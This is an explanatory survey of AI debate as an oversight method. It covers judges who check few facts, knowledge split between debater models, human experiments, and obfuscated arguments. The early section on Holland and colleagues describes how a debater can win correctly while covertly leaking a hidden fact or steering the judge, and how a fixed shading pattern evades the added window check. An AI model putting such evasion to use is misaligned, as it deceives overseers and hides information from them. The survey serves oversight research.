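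In real debates, unlike in this model, the debaters take turns. Gentzkow and Kamenica warn that senders who move in turn may all stay quiet if each fears that one disclosure will provoke others. This fear should not keep both sides quiet in a zero-sum debate where either can run a decisive test, because running the test secures a debater's share of wins whatever happens next. A bigger difference is that the model's senders know no more than the receiver when they choose their tests. A debater that already knows the seal is sound will choose its tests accordingly, and a clever judge would learn from the choice as well as the result.

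### A correct verdict with something added

Opposed debaters correct each other only on the question that decides who wins. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study what else a debater can lead the judge to believe while arguing for a correct verdict. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and one debater also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage. That debater can prove the bridge is unsafe with evidence chosen to suggest poor maintenance. If the opponent's reward depends only on the verdict about safety, the opponent has no reason to present evidence of another cause.

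In the *strategic interactive oversight* framework, each debater has two objectives. The task objective is what the debate rewards, such as winning. The latent objective is some other effect on the judge. The debater looks for the strategy that best serves both while keeping its chance of winning above a set level. It can pursue the latent objective whenever there are several ways to win.

In one of their examples, a program's answers are all correct but still carry a hint about a hidden fact. The program must find any marked entry in a list, and it returns the first one it comes across in a random search. Suppose the hidden fact determines which half of the list contains three quarters of the marked entries. The answer then comes from that half three times out of four, which gives the hint. If the program can choose where to look, it can make the hint stronger without giving a wrong answer.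 A debater that has to point out one dangerous crack in the bridge has the same freedom if there are several, and can always choose a rusty one.

The main results concern the version of doubly-efficient debate in which human answers vary. Alice and Bob each estimate the probability at every step from samples, so the rules for challenging Alice's reports must tolerate small differences. Alice can exploit this tolerance by shading every report slightly up if the hidden fact is true and slightly down if it is false. Each report is not strictly honest but is close enough to the truth to survive a challenge.

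Holland and colleagues derived the resulting trade-off mathematically and did not test it on AI models. Shading her reports slightly barely affects Alice's chance of winning, but if she shades them more, Bob challenges her and wins. The total information leaked grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shading, until the judge's record contains a substantial part of the hidden fact. In the most stable computations the theorem covers, Bob challenges a report that differs from his own estimate by a third of a percentage point, and Alice can safely shade hers by up to about 0.04 percentage points. At that level, the leak becomes substantial after millions of steps. This is far longer than any debate between people, but the protocol is meant for very long computations.

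Any hidden fact that leaks in this model is true, and it is in the record whether or not the judge notices it. The leak might do harm because the fact is confidential, or because it influences a later decision, such as whom to blame for the state of the bridge. Holland and colleagues mention that a latent objective could instead be to push the judge towards a particular belief, true or false.

As a partial remedy, they let Bob challenge a run of reports as well as a single one. Random errors tend to cancel over many steps, but a steady bias does not, so challenging a window of 100 steps can detect shading about ten times smaller than challenging a single step can. They prove that Alice still wins with probability at least 3/5 if she is right and reports without shading. If she steadily shades by more than the new limit, she wins with probability at most 1/150.

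This extra check requires more samples of human judgment. In the most stable case, the published formula raises the number from about 20 million for a challenge to one step to about 4 billion for a challenge to 100 steps. The check is also aimed at only one strategy. Alice could instead shade half of her reports up and the other half down in a fixed pattern, and reverse the pattern when the hidden fact was false. The deviations would then cancel and Bob's challenge would fail, but anyone who knew the pattern could still read the message.

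## A judge who can check only a few facts

Even if rival debaters disclose everything they have, a judge who cannot read ten years of maintenance records may have time to confirm only one or two of the disputed facts. How often that judge gets the answer wrong depends on the question and on the rules of the debate, including who decides which facts to check.

### The debate game

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give a general model for measuring such errors. It begins with a set of possible *worlds*, each a full description of how things might be, and a prior over them. The game then runs as follows:

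1. Chance selects the actual world, and both debaters see it, along with a question.
2. Each debater picks an answer without seeing the other's.
3. The debaters take turns making arguments until the debate ends.
4. The judge runs one *experiment*, which reveals something about the world but usually not everything.
5. The judge scores the debaters on the arguments and the result of the experiment. The scoring is zero-sum, and the higher scorer's answer becomes the outcome.

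The *debate error* is the distance between that outcome and the truth. For example, if the question is which restaurant to visit, the error could be the diner's dissatisfaction, and the experiment could be comparing two menus. A debate promotes truth if the error is zero in every possible world when both debaters play optimally.

### Revealing one feature at a time

Most of Kovařík and Carey's results are about a simplified version called *feature debate*, which they based on the digit game. A world is an endless list of features, and the answer depends on some of them. Each argument reveals the true value of one feature, and in a debate of N rounds each debater makes N arguments. The judge updates correctly on the revealed values but ignores that the debaters chose them strategically. Debaters lose points if their answer is far from the judge's final estimate and gain points if their opponent's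 is.

The judge can check one feature per debate. Kovařík and Carey leave lying out of their model, though they say a fuller model might allow it. If debater A misstated a feature, debater B could point this out, and the judge could check that feature and penalise A, so A would not benefit from lying.

This argument assumes that B knows the feature too. Kovařík and Carey propose extending the model to debaters who see only part of the world, which they consider especially relevant to questions about human preferences. In such a debate, B might not recognise A's lie, and might use the judge's only check on a true claim.

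If the answer depends on at most N features, N rounds are enough. Either debater alone can reveal all the relevant features, so the other cannot keep the judge from the truth. With fewer rounds, the debate can produce a badly wrong answer.

Suppose three switches control a hall light, which is on when an odd number of them are up. The judge cannot see the light or the switches, and knows only that each switch is up 10% of the time, independently of the others. In fact all three are up, so the light is on. Debater A wants the judge to give a high probability that the light is on, and debater B wants a low one. Each gets one turn, and can either reveal the position of one switch or mention something irrelevant, such as the colour of the wall.

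| Switches revealed, all of them up | Judge's probability that the light is on |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| One | 82% |
| Two | 10% |
| Three | 100% |

If A goes first and reveals a switch, B reveals another and the estimate falls to 10%. A does better to talk about the wall, in which case B does the same and the estimate stays at 24%. If B goes first, A can always bring the estimate to 82% by revealing a switch if B hasn't and talking about the wall if B has.

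Going second is never a disadvantage in feature debate, and here it moves the estimate by 58 percentage points. Kovařík and Carey prove that when the speaking order is random, the debaters' best answers lie between the two final estimates. Both debaters know that the light is on, but their best answers are between 24% and 82%, so the debate error is at least 0.18 and may be as high as 0.76.

Three rounds would let A reveal every switch. Being even one round short can make the error very large. For any N, Kovařík and Carey construct a question about N + 1 features on which the error in the worst world is 1, the largest possible, and another on which the error averages 1/2. The second is like the light with switches that are equally likely to be up or down. The judge stays at 50% until the last switch is revealed, and neither debater can reveal them all alone.

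Kovařík and Carey suggest that developers swap the speaking order and compare the scores. A large difference is a warning sign that developers can spot without knowing the right answer. But a small difference doesn't show that the debate is accurate. Suppose a pump is safe only if its seal, valve and bearing are all sound, and each is sound half the time. If all three are sound, debater A can prove only one of them sound in a single turn, while debater B says nothing relevant. Whoever speaks first, the judge ends up with a probability of 0.25 that the pump is safe, an error of 0.75.

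A dishonest debater can also waste the other's turns. If B reveals that the seal came from a faulty batch, A may have to use a turn to reveal that the factory later replaced it. The two facts cancel out, but A has one fewer turn for the rest of its case.

Short debates work better on questions where each fact is independent evidence for or against an answer. Each debater reveals its strongest facts, and the order makes no difference. Any error comes from evidence the debaters had no time to reveal. Suppose the judge starts at 50%, A has ten reports that each double the odds in its favour, and B has one that divides them by eight. After one turn each, the odds are 1 to 4, and the judge gives A's answer a 20% chance of being right. If the judge saw all eleven reports, the odds would be 128 to 1, and the judge would give it over 99%.

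### The best rules for a two-fact debate

The judge in feature debate learns nothing from the debaters' choice of which facts to reveal. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) looked for rules that use those choices. In their model, each of five equally important aspects is equally likely to support either side, and the side that most of them support is right.

For example, an expert might write five reports, one for each weekday, saying which of two television channels has better programmes that day. Debater A argues for one channel and debater B for the other. Both have read all five reports, but the judge has time for only two. Each debater can show only reports that favour its own side. The 32 possible combinations of verdicts in the reports are equally likely. The table compares the best rule for each format with a judge who reads two reports at random, without debaters.

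| Format | Mistakes in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| The judge picks two reports at random | 10 on average |
| A and B each show a report at the same time | 5 |
| A shows two reports and B is silent | 4 |
| A shows a report, then B answers with one | 3 |

One of the best rules for the last format is this:

| If A shows the report for | B wins only by answering with the report for |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
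| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

A wrongly wins if its only favourable reports are those for Monday and Tuesday, or those for Wednesday and Thursday. A wrongly loses if its only favourable reports are those for Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

Under this rule, Wednesday's report defeats Tuesday's but not Monday's. All the reports carry equal weight, but the judge can infer different things about the ones that stay hidden. If A opens with Monday's report, B could win with Tuesday's if it favoured B. By answering with Wednesday's instead, B in effect admits that Tuesday's favours A. A then has two days and B has one, so A has the majority unless both remaining reports favour B, and the probability that A is right is 3/4.

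If A opens with Tuesday's report, the judge can infer that Monday's favours B, because otherwise A could have opened with Monday's and won. If B answers with Wednesday's report, then Monday's and Wednesday's both favour B. Thursday's and Friday's cannot both favour A, because A could then have won by opening with Thursday's. So at least three reports favour B, and B must be right.

If A opens with either Monday's report or Wednesday's and B replies with the other, A wins. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model contains a pair like this. This apparent flaw in how people argue may therefore be a sensible response to having little time.

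People seem to share some of this intuition. When Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether Wednesday's or Thursday's report would better answer Tuesday's, 69% chose Wednesday's. Of another 62 students, 78% chose evidence about education in Brussels, rather than Mexico City, Manila or Cairo, as the best reply to evidence about Amsterdam. A later note, *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, suggests that listeners take a distant reply as an admission that the debater had no closer one.

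The optimal rule would be hard to explain to a human judge. If the aspects are the five cities Bangkok, Manila, Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, a simpler rule is that B must answer a Far Eastern city with the other Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the Far East. This is the best debate rule that refers only to those two groups, and the judge makes seven mistakes under it. If only A speaks and must show two cities from the same group, the judge makes only four. A judge who needs a simple rule may therefore do better without the second debater.

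### Claims that the opponent can refute

Under all of these rules, debaters can only show genuine evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that the judge would never make a mistake if A could make a claim without proving it. A would list three days that it says favour its channel, and B would win only by showing that one of them doesn't. If most days favour A's channel, A can list three that do. Otherwise, B can refute at least one. The judge would read at most one report.

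The same approach works for the hall light. If A may claim that all three switches are up, B can point to a switch that is down, and the judge needs to check only that one. Feature debate excludes lies and therefore also excludes such claims, and Kovařík and Carey expect debates to be more efficient when debaters can make them. The judge in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol needs so few queries for the same reason.

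An informed opponent helps the judge because it knows which claim is false. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who hears only one speaker. In one example, three aspects are each good or bad with equal probability, and the listener should accept the speaker's request if at least two are good. The listener can check only one aspect, and does best by asking the speaker to name two good ones, checking one of those at random and accepting if it is good. A speaker with only one good aspect, which happens in 3/8 of cases, names it along with a bad one and succeeds half the time. The listener is therefore wrong in 3/16 of cases. An opponent who knew the aspects could tell the listener to check the bad one, and the listener would then make no mistakes.

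One random check can work without an opponent if the speaker cares about the listener's estimate rather than a yes-or-no decision. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, give the example of a firm that wants to know a programmer's total skill in mathematics and coding but can test only one of them. Suppose the true scores are 0.6 in mathematics and 0.2 in coding. The firm asks the programmer what share of the total is mathematics, then gives the mathematics test with that probability. An honest programmer says 75%. Whichever test the firm gives, it can then work out the other score and the correct total of 0.8.

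If the candidate says 50% instead, the firm estimates 1.2 after a mathematics test and 0.4 after a coding test. The average is still 0.8, so the candidate gains nothing by lying. The method can fail if the candidate's reward isn't proportional to the total. Carroll and Egorov prove that no such scheme can reveal everything if being better at one skill makes the other more valuable to the candidate.

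A speaker who wants the judge to say yes can instead direct the check towards the strongest point in its favour. Ball and Gao's *Checking Cheap Talk* (2025) models a seller who tells a buyer which features of a product are best, and a buyer who checks one feature before deciding. If each of three features is good half the time, a random check has a 50% chance of finding a good one. If the seller names the best feature and the buyer checks it, the chance is 87.5%. The buyer understands that a good result is weaker evidence when the seller has chosen the feature, but at some prices will still buy after seeing one. The seller's advice can therefore raise sales, although it would have no influence if the buyer could check nothing.

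Sometimes an opponent knows that a claim is false but not where the mistake is, and has to pick at random. In the example of the published papers from Li and colleagues, the guaranteed one in four chance of success shrinks with each further level of claims. With three levels of 99 claims at each step, the chance is 1 in 64. About 190 repetitions would give a 95% chance of finding a false claim among the nearly one million at the bottom.

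### An experiment with fictional worlds

In April 2026, a researcher tested whether a few checks help when the judge chooses which facts to check. An AI model wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Each question required combining several facts. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy relative to its rival's.

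Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, both with the description, argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge was either another copy of that model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It saw only the arguments, whereas judges in some other experiments see verified quotations from a hidden text. After the debate, the judge could ask an *oracle*, another copy of the larger model that had the description, whether the description supported a particular claim. The oracle could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

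The researcher ran three debates on each question, 318 in all, and gave the judges different numbers of checks. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | Not tested |

Two checks increased the larger judge's mistakes from 6 debates to 30. The researcher read the debates that a judge had got right without checks and wrong with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, it asked about a true or roughly true claim by the honest debater, and the oracle indicated that the claim was false. For instance, the judge asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the party had paid but didn't mention a dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed".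 It answered "no", and the judge then trusted the honest debater less.

In about 80% of its cases, the smaller judge asked the oracle about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The oracle confirmed the statement, and the judge wrongly took this as support for that debater's whole argument.

The researcher thinks the oracle's errors may come more from the experiment's design than from a weakness in debate. A better oracle might remove many of them. Mistaking a true detail for a strong case may become less common as models improve, but people make this mistake too.

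The dishonest debater won no debates when the judge had 20 checks, but this is weak evidence because there were only 39 debates. If its true success rate were still 5.3%, as with five checks, it would have about a one in eight chance of winning none of them.

The larger judge did well with no checks at all, perhaps because nobody had trained these models to win. The result that opposed debaters tell a judge nothing when it cannot check any facts assumes that they play as well as possible. In the blockade debate that the researcher published, the dishonest side accepted some of the facts that hurt its case and argued that they mattered less, when it could have denied them or invented others. A debater trained on the verdicts would have a reason to learn to deny or invent facts.

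The judges also had to decide for themselves what to check. In the models where one check is enough, an opponent who knows the facts directs the judge to a false claim. The researcher did not test whether the checks would have helped if the honest debater had chosen them.

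## Knowledge held by one debater or split between the two

Developers must choose between debating two copies of one model and two different models. A copy is well placed to expose its opponent's lies because both have the same knowledge, which is why cross-examination depends on copies. But a different model may contribute many facts that a second copy could not add, and its opponent may be unable to contest them.

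Suppose only debater A's training data included the manufacturer's service bulletins, and A says that seals from this batch crack in the cold. Two copies of debater B would never have told the judge this. But B cannot tell whether A is recalling a bulletin or inventing one, so if A has no bulletin to show, the judge has only A's word.

### How much a second model can add

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, tries to measure what debaters gain from knowing different things. The paper compares debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a training method in which a single model criticises its own answers against written principles.

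Language models represent text as long lists of numbers, and each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that the arrows for a model's possible answers all lie in a flat part of this space, called a *subspace*, which depends on what the model learned in training. The floor and one wall of a room would be two such subspaces. Another arrow, of length 1, points towards the answers that the written principles favour. A model's best score, K, is the length of this arrow's shadow on the model's subspace. K is 1 if the arrow lies within the subspace and 0 if it is at right angles to it.

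*Principal angles* describe how far apart two subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions at right angles to those already chosen, until none are left. The floor and the wall share the line where they meet, so their first angle is 0° and their second is 90°. Two models have the same knowledge if every angle is 0°, and none in common if every angle is 90°.

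The *private information value*, written η (the Greek letter eta), is the length of the part of the favoured arrow that the second model can reach and the first cannot. This part is at right angles to everything the first model can reach, so Pythagoras's theorem gives √(K² + η²) as the best score for both models together. If K belongs to the better of the two models, the advantage of debate over using that model alone is:

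Δ = √(K² + η²) − K

If K is 0.8 and η is 0.1, the advantage is about 0.006. Doubling η to 0.2 roughly quadruples it, to 0.025. If K and η are both 0.6, it is about 0.25. Young describes a "phase transition" between private knowledge that hardly matters and knowledge that matters a great deal, although the advantage given by the formula changes smoothly.

Each added model raises the best score by less than the one before. If four models each contribute 0.5 in directions at right angles to one another, the best score is 0.50 with one model, 0.71 with two, 0.87 with three and 1.00 with four.

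Young distinguishes three cases. When the debaters share all relevant knowledge, η is zero and debate cannot beat a single model. When the knowledge is one-sided, only one debater knows the better answer. When it is compositional, or split between the debaters, the best answer combines knowledge from both, and the rules of the debate determine whether they find it.

Irving and colleagues proposed using the same network for both debaters, but in Young's model, debate is worthless under that setup. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that the errors of AI models become more alike as the models become more capable, and that oversight works better when the models differ. Young offers the debate model as an explanation for these findings.

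### Does debate pool what the models know?

The formula depends on debate combining both models' knowledge, which Young assumes without deriving. The stated assumption is that, in equilibrium, debate can reach any answer available to either model. But the formula also counts answers that mix directions from both subspaces, which usually neither model can produce alone. If debate only let the judge choose between A's best answer and B's best answer, it would do no better than the better model alone, and Δ would be zero.

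Pooling in this mathematical sense can also, surprisingly, give nearly identical models a large advantage from debate. For example, suppose two models are lines on a sheet of paper, 10° apart, and the favoured arrow is at right angles to the line midway between them. Each model alone scores 0.09. Together the two lines span the whole sheet, so the pooled score is 1 and debate has an advantage of 0.91, whereas two identical models would have no advantage. Young's result that similar models gain little from debate therefore needs the further assumption that the favoured arrow leans equally towards the matching directions in the two subspaces.

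The example of one-sided knowledge in Young's paper actually involves knowledge split between the two debaters. The models are like the floor and the wall, and the favoured arrow points halfway between a direction that only the first can reach and one that only the second can reach. Each model scores 0.71 alone, and together they score 1. Young argues that each debater must reveal its private knowledge or lose to the other's answer. But if each debater argues for its own direction, neither proposes the combination that scores 1.

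In this model, debate cannot have an advantage when only one debater has extra knowledge, because Δ compares debate with the better debater working alone. If A knows everything relevant that B knows, A's best score alone already equals the best score from pooling their knowledge.

Young also assumes that the judge scores every answer perfectly. With such a judge, developers could train one model on the scores and would not need a rival to point out lies. Copies are useful in debate because real judges can miss a false answer, but Young's formula leaves this benefit out. It measures how much a second model could improve the best available answer, not whether the judge can recognise that answer. Young acknowledges that human judges make mistakes and that debaters may be able to manipulate them.

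For simplicity, Young also assumes that scoring is linear, so each piece of knowledge earns credit separately. One example drops this assumption and makes the score the smaller of two contributions, so half an answer is worth nothing. A proposes its half and B adds the other, and the resulting score is higher than either could reach alone. But a debater that wants to win has no obvious reason to complete its opponent's answer.

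### When competition gets in the way

Young studies this problem with a game in which each debater either contributes its private knowledge to a joint answer or argues for its own position. Suppose the answer scores 1 if both contribute, 0.7 if both argue and 0.2 if only one contributes. Each debater receives that score, plus a bonus if it argued. Debater A chooses first, and debater B sees A's choice before making its own.

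If the bonus is 0.2 and A contributes, B gets 1 by contributing and 0.4 by arguing, so B contributes. If A argues, B argues too, and each gets 0.9. A therefore contributes, and the debate produces the best answer.

With a bonus of 0.4, B would still contribute if A did. But each now gets 1.1 when both argue, so A argues, B does the same, and the answer scores only 0.7. The threshold is a bonus of 0.3, the difference between the answer's score when both contribute and when both argue.

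Based on this, Young suggests that combining knowledge may require weaker competition than catching lies does. The game only loosely resembles a zero-sum debate, since both players receive the joint score and both can collect the bonus. A debater rewarded only for winning would gain nothing from the joint score, so even the smallest bonus for arguing would stop it from contributing.

Models may also learn from each other as they debate. In another version of Young's model, B reveals one private direction per round and A learns it, so the number of useful rounds is at most the number of private directions that matter. Young expects this number to be small for variants of one base model and possibly large for models trained on different text. If B reveals only irrelevant directions, A learns nothing useful, however long the debate lasts.

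### Two halves of an answer

A judge can sometimes combine what two opposing debaters know. Suppose a pump's housing takes either a small or a large seal, and the seal is sound exactly when its size matches the housing. Both sizes are equally likely for each part, so the prior for "sound" is now 0.5. Debater A has seen only the housing, debater B has seen only the seal, and the judge can see neither. A still wants the verdict "sound", and B wants "not sound".

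The judge asks both debaters to write down the size they saw, without showing each other, and answers "sound" if the sizes match. If B is honest, A can't tell which size B will write, so A has a 50% chance of a match whatever it writes. The same is true for B if A is honest. Neither can gain by lying, so honest reporting is an equilibrium, and the judge is then always right without checking anything.

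The earlier result that opposed debaters tell such a judge nothing does not apply, because neither debater knows whether it is defending the truth.

A and B have to report at the same time. If A says first that the housing takes a small seal, B will say that the seal is large, whatever B has seen. If B goes first, A will repeat the size B gave. A judge who understands this will ignore whoever speaks second. But the judge needs to know the sizes of both parts, and so is right only half the time, the same as with no debate.

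Giving both debaters all the evidence protects the judge when they can show documents, but it does harm here. If A sees the seal as well as the housing but can't prove anything, A knows the state and the judge is back to guessing.

### Why the honest equilibrium is fragile

In this example, a debater is equally likely to win whether it reports honestly or lies. If A always lied and B was honest, each would still win half the time, and the judge would be wrong every time. If each debater lied at random in 10% of debates, the judge would be right when both told the truth or both lied, which would happen in 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 of debates.

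Training on the verdicts would not correct this, because a debater that lies wins exactly as often as one that tells the truth, so the reward favours neither. The debater's behaviour would depend on something else, such as a habit from earlier training or the effort needed to inspect the part properly.

A debater also stops being indifferent once it can guess what the other will report. Suppose 60% of seals are large, housings are still evenly divided, and B is honest. A's best strategy is now to write "large" every time, which wins 60% of debates. Whenever the housing takes a small seal, A's report is false and the verdict is wrong, so the judge's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. AI systems trained on overlapping data could often make such guesses about each other.

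A judge who knew these odds could make the debaters indifferent again. When B reports a large seal, the judge would reverse the usual verdict one time in six. Each debater would then win half the time whatever it wrote, and if both were honest the judge would be right in 90% of cases. But the judge would need to know the odds exactly and follow a rule that sometimes requires a verdict they believe is wrong. Even then, the debaters would gain nothing by being honest.

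### Laboratory trials with a hidden fact

Economists and political scientists have tested related situations with people. *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) compared two ways of running a trial. In the adversarial procedure, the two parties controlled the evidence, and a referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial procedure, the referee controlled the investigation, and the parties were only witnesses.

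In experiments run over several years, the party who deserved to lose knew a discrediting fact. The opponent knew nothing about it in the "private" version and had a clue to what it was in the "correlated" version. The inquisitorial procedure brought out more hidden facts and led to more accurate decisions in the private version, while the adversarial procedure did better on both measures in the correlated version.

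If this carries over to AI debate, a rival may need to know only enough to work out where to look, rather than everything its opponent knows. Two different models with overlapping knowledge might then challenge each other and still contribute different facts. However, the opponent's clue helped because the parties had a procedure for revealing the fact. A clue about the size of a seal would not help B if nobody could show the judge the seal.

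*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) examines trials in which the decisive fact stayed hidden. Referees in the adversarial procedure were more inclined than those in the inquisitorial one to split the money at stake equally. Their decisions also did not follow Shin's theory, in which a judge holds silence against the side more likely to have had proof. A debate that relies on the judge drawing the right conclusion from silence may therefore work less well with real people than with the theory's ideal judges.

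### Opposed experts who both know the answer

In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) tested whether people learn from two experts with opposite interests. They had 324 students answer mathematics questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test. Students had 60 seconds to choose between two possible answers to each question. They gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave a question blank.

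For each question, the experimenters picked two students at random and showed both the correct answer, so the two had the same knowledge. These experts each recommended an answer to the other students, who acted as jurors. One expert gained 50 cents for every juror who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every juror who didn't. The other had the reverse incentives. The jurors knew that the experts were opponents but not which one was on their side. Since the jurors had only the recommendations to go on, they should in theory have ignored them.

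In other versions, the experimenters fined experts for lying, or replaced false recommendations with the correct answer before the jurors saw them. They sometimes combined this check with a fine for experts caught lying. They also tried letting the experts exchange reasons. The table gives the estimated change in a juror's chance of answering correctly, compared with students who had no experts.

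| Conditions for the experts | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Recommendations only | +14 |
| $15 fine for lying | +56 |
| $5 fine for lying | +50 |
| $1 fine for lying | +51 |
| Verification every time | +54 |
| Verification half the time | +23 |
| Verification half the time, with a $1 fine if caught | +46 |
| Exchange of reasons, free | +44 |
| Exchange of reasons, $1 for each one | +43 |

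The 14-point gain from recommendations alone could be due to chance. It came from questions on which both experts told the truth, where jurors were 37 points more likely to answer correctly. Boudreau and McCubbins think the jurors assumed that two matching recommendations must be true. That was a good assumption in this experiment because both experts lied on the same question only twice.

The assumption would have failed if the experts had understood their incentives. Boudreau and McCubbins explain that if the jurors ignore both experts, the hostile expert has nothing to lose by telling the truth. But once jurors start to trust matching answers, the hostile expert can do better by disagreeing. The indifference in the pump example, by contrast, persists when the judge acts on the reports. AI debaters trained for many rounds would have more opportunity than these students had to discover that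 they can gain by lying. The experimenters chose new experts for each question so that nobody could build a reputation.

Even small fines for lying worked well. A $1 fine raised accuracy almost as much as a $15 fine, although an expert facing 11 jurors could earn up to $5.50 by fooling them all. But the experimenters could fine every lie only because they knew the correct answers.

In the exchange of reasons, which needed no outside check, each expert could give up to three reasons, either chosen from a list of correct and incorrect ones or written by the expert. The jurors then read the whole exchange. The hostile expert always lied and the friendly one always told the truth, so their recommendations never matched. The jurors still did much better than students working alone.

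The question gave the jurors every fact they needed, so a good reason could help them work out the answer themselves. Boudreau and McCubbins had predicted improvement only where a reason was clear enough to do this. Their result is therefore encouraging for debates in which the judge has the facts but lacks a calculation. But a judge who has never seen a pump seal cannot confirm its condition by following an argument.

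Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, used the same experiments to compare student jurors of different ability, whose SAT mathematics scores ranged from 450 (around the 27th percentile) to a perfect 800. When jurors received only recommendations, weaker students still made worse decisions than stronger ones. Fines, verification and the exchange of reasons closed this gap, but did less to close the gap between hard and easy questions.

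Some of the errors had little to do with the experts. Even when the experimenters guaranteed that both recommendations were correct, some jurors chose the other answer. Students who had behaved oddly said afterwards that they had been bored, made a mistake or wanted to see what would happen.

### Can people combine two reports?

In the seal and housing example, the judge must combine two reports that are useless on their own. Comparing two sizes is easy, but people do badly when the reports take more work to combine. Vespa and Wilson tested this in *Communication with multiple senders* (2016) with 249 students at New York University. Two senders saw a point on each of two circles. Each circle had 360 possible positions, so there were 129,600 combinations. The senders recommended positions at the same time, and a receiver then chose one on each circle.

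Receivers earned $20 for choosing both points exactly and less the further their choices were from the true points, down to $5. Senders were paid on the same scale, but for how close the choices were to their own ideal points, which differed from the true ones in directions the receiver knew. In the simplest version, each sender wanted the receiver to choose the true position on one circle and a position 60° away on the other. The receiver could learn both points by following each sender on the circle where that sender had no bias.

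In two other versions, both senders had a bias on both circles. Full revelation was still an equilibrium, but the receiver had to use the reports on one circle to interpret those on the other. Suppose the true positions are 100° and 200°. Sender X lowers its report on the first circle and raises its report on the second by the same amount. Sender Y raises both of its reports by the same amount. The receiver knows these directions but not the amounts.

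| | First circle | Second circle |
|---|---|---|
| True position | 100° | 200° |
| X's report, shifted by 40° | 60° | 240° |
| Y's report, shifted by 60° | 160° | 260° |
| Midpoint of the reports | 110° | 250° |

The senders shifted their reports in opposite directions on the first circle, so the 100° between those reports is the sum of the two shifts, and the average shift is 50°. Both senders shifted up on the second circle, so the receiver subtracts 50° from the midpoint there and gets 200°. The reports there are 20° apart, so Y shifted by 20° more than X. This puts the midpoint on the first circle 10° too high, so the receiver subtracts 10° and gets 100°.

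Receivers did not do this. Vespa and Wilson scored their choices on a scale where 0% was no better than ignoring the senders and 100% was exactly right. In the final five rounds, receivers averaged 77% in the simplest version, 56% in one with unequal biases on each circle, and 39% in one where all the biases were 45°, as in the example. In the simplest version, 58 of 240 choices were exactly right, compared with one of 665 in the other two.

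Variation in how the senders exaggerated explained at most half of the loss. Receivers responded sensibly to the biases within each circle, for instance by giving more weight to the less biased sender, but they ignored what they could have learned about one circle from the other.

A receiver who corrects the reports properly removes a shift of any size, so the senders are indifferent about how far to shift them. In practice, most senders exaggerated roughly in the direction of their own interests, and the average report was close to the sender's ideal point. The correction needs only the direction to be right, so the reports stayed informative even though the theory did not determine the size of the shift. In the seal and housing example, by contrast, one false report reverses the verdict.

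Which messages were available also mattered in Lai, Lim and Wang's two-sender study. In an earlier draft, *Experimental Implementations and Robustness*, they report that people behaved more as the theory predicts when the senders could not send combinations of messages that made no sense in equilibrium. Limiting the messages no longer helped when such combinations remained possible and the equilibrium relied on implausible beliefs about them.

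Vespa and Wilson suggest that whoever sets the terms of a discussion should try to divide it so that each adviser is unbiased about one part, as in their simplest version. A zero-sum debate over a single verdict cannot be divided this way.

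## Arguments whose flaw is too costly to find

A judge may have every relevant fact and be able to check any single step of an argument, but still not know which step to check. Most guarantees for debate rely on the opponent to find the flaw in a false argument and point the judge to it. But a flaw can be too hard for the opponent to find, even when both debaters know it must exist.

### A number with hidden factors

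*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls these *obfuscated arguments*. They appeared in the same debates over physics problems that led to cross-examination. The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks some number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob can run a quick test that shows RSA-2048 isn't prime without revealing its factors. He therefore knows that at least one of Alice's two claims is false, but not which one. If he could always tell, he could find a factor by repeated halving, and widely used encryption relies on factoring such numbers being infeasible.

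The smaller factor is one of about 10³⁰⁸ candidates. About 1,024 halvings would narrow them to one number, which the judge could check with one division. But if Bob chooses halves at random, his chance of reaching the factor is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸.

Bob can say only that one of Alice's steps must be wrong, and Alice can say the same about his argument. Bob argues that a certain lemma is true, and that the lemma guarantees his test is right whenever the test reports that a number isn't prime. Alice replies that one of these steps contains a mistake, though she can't tell which. If the judge checks steps at random, every step of Bob's argument will be correct, and so will almost every step of Alice's.

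Barnes and Christiano found no way for the judge to tell a sound argument from one with a hidden flaw except by checking enough steps to rule one out. If developers could check that many steps, they wouldn't need a debate, because they could have both debaters write out their whole proofs and run a checker over them.

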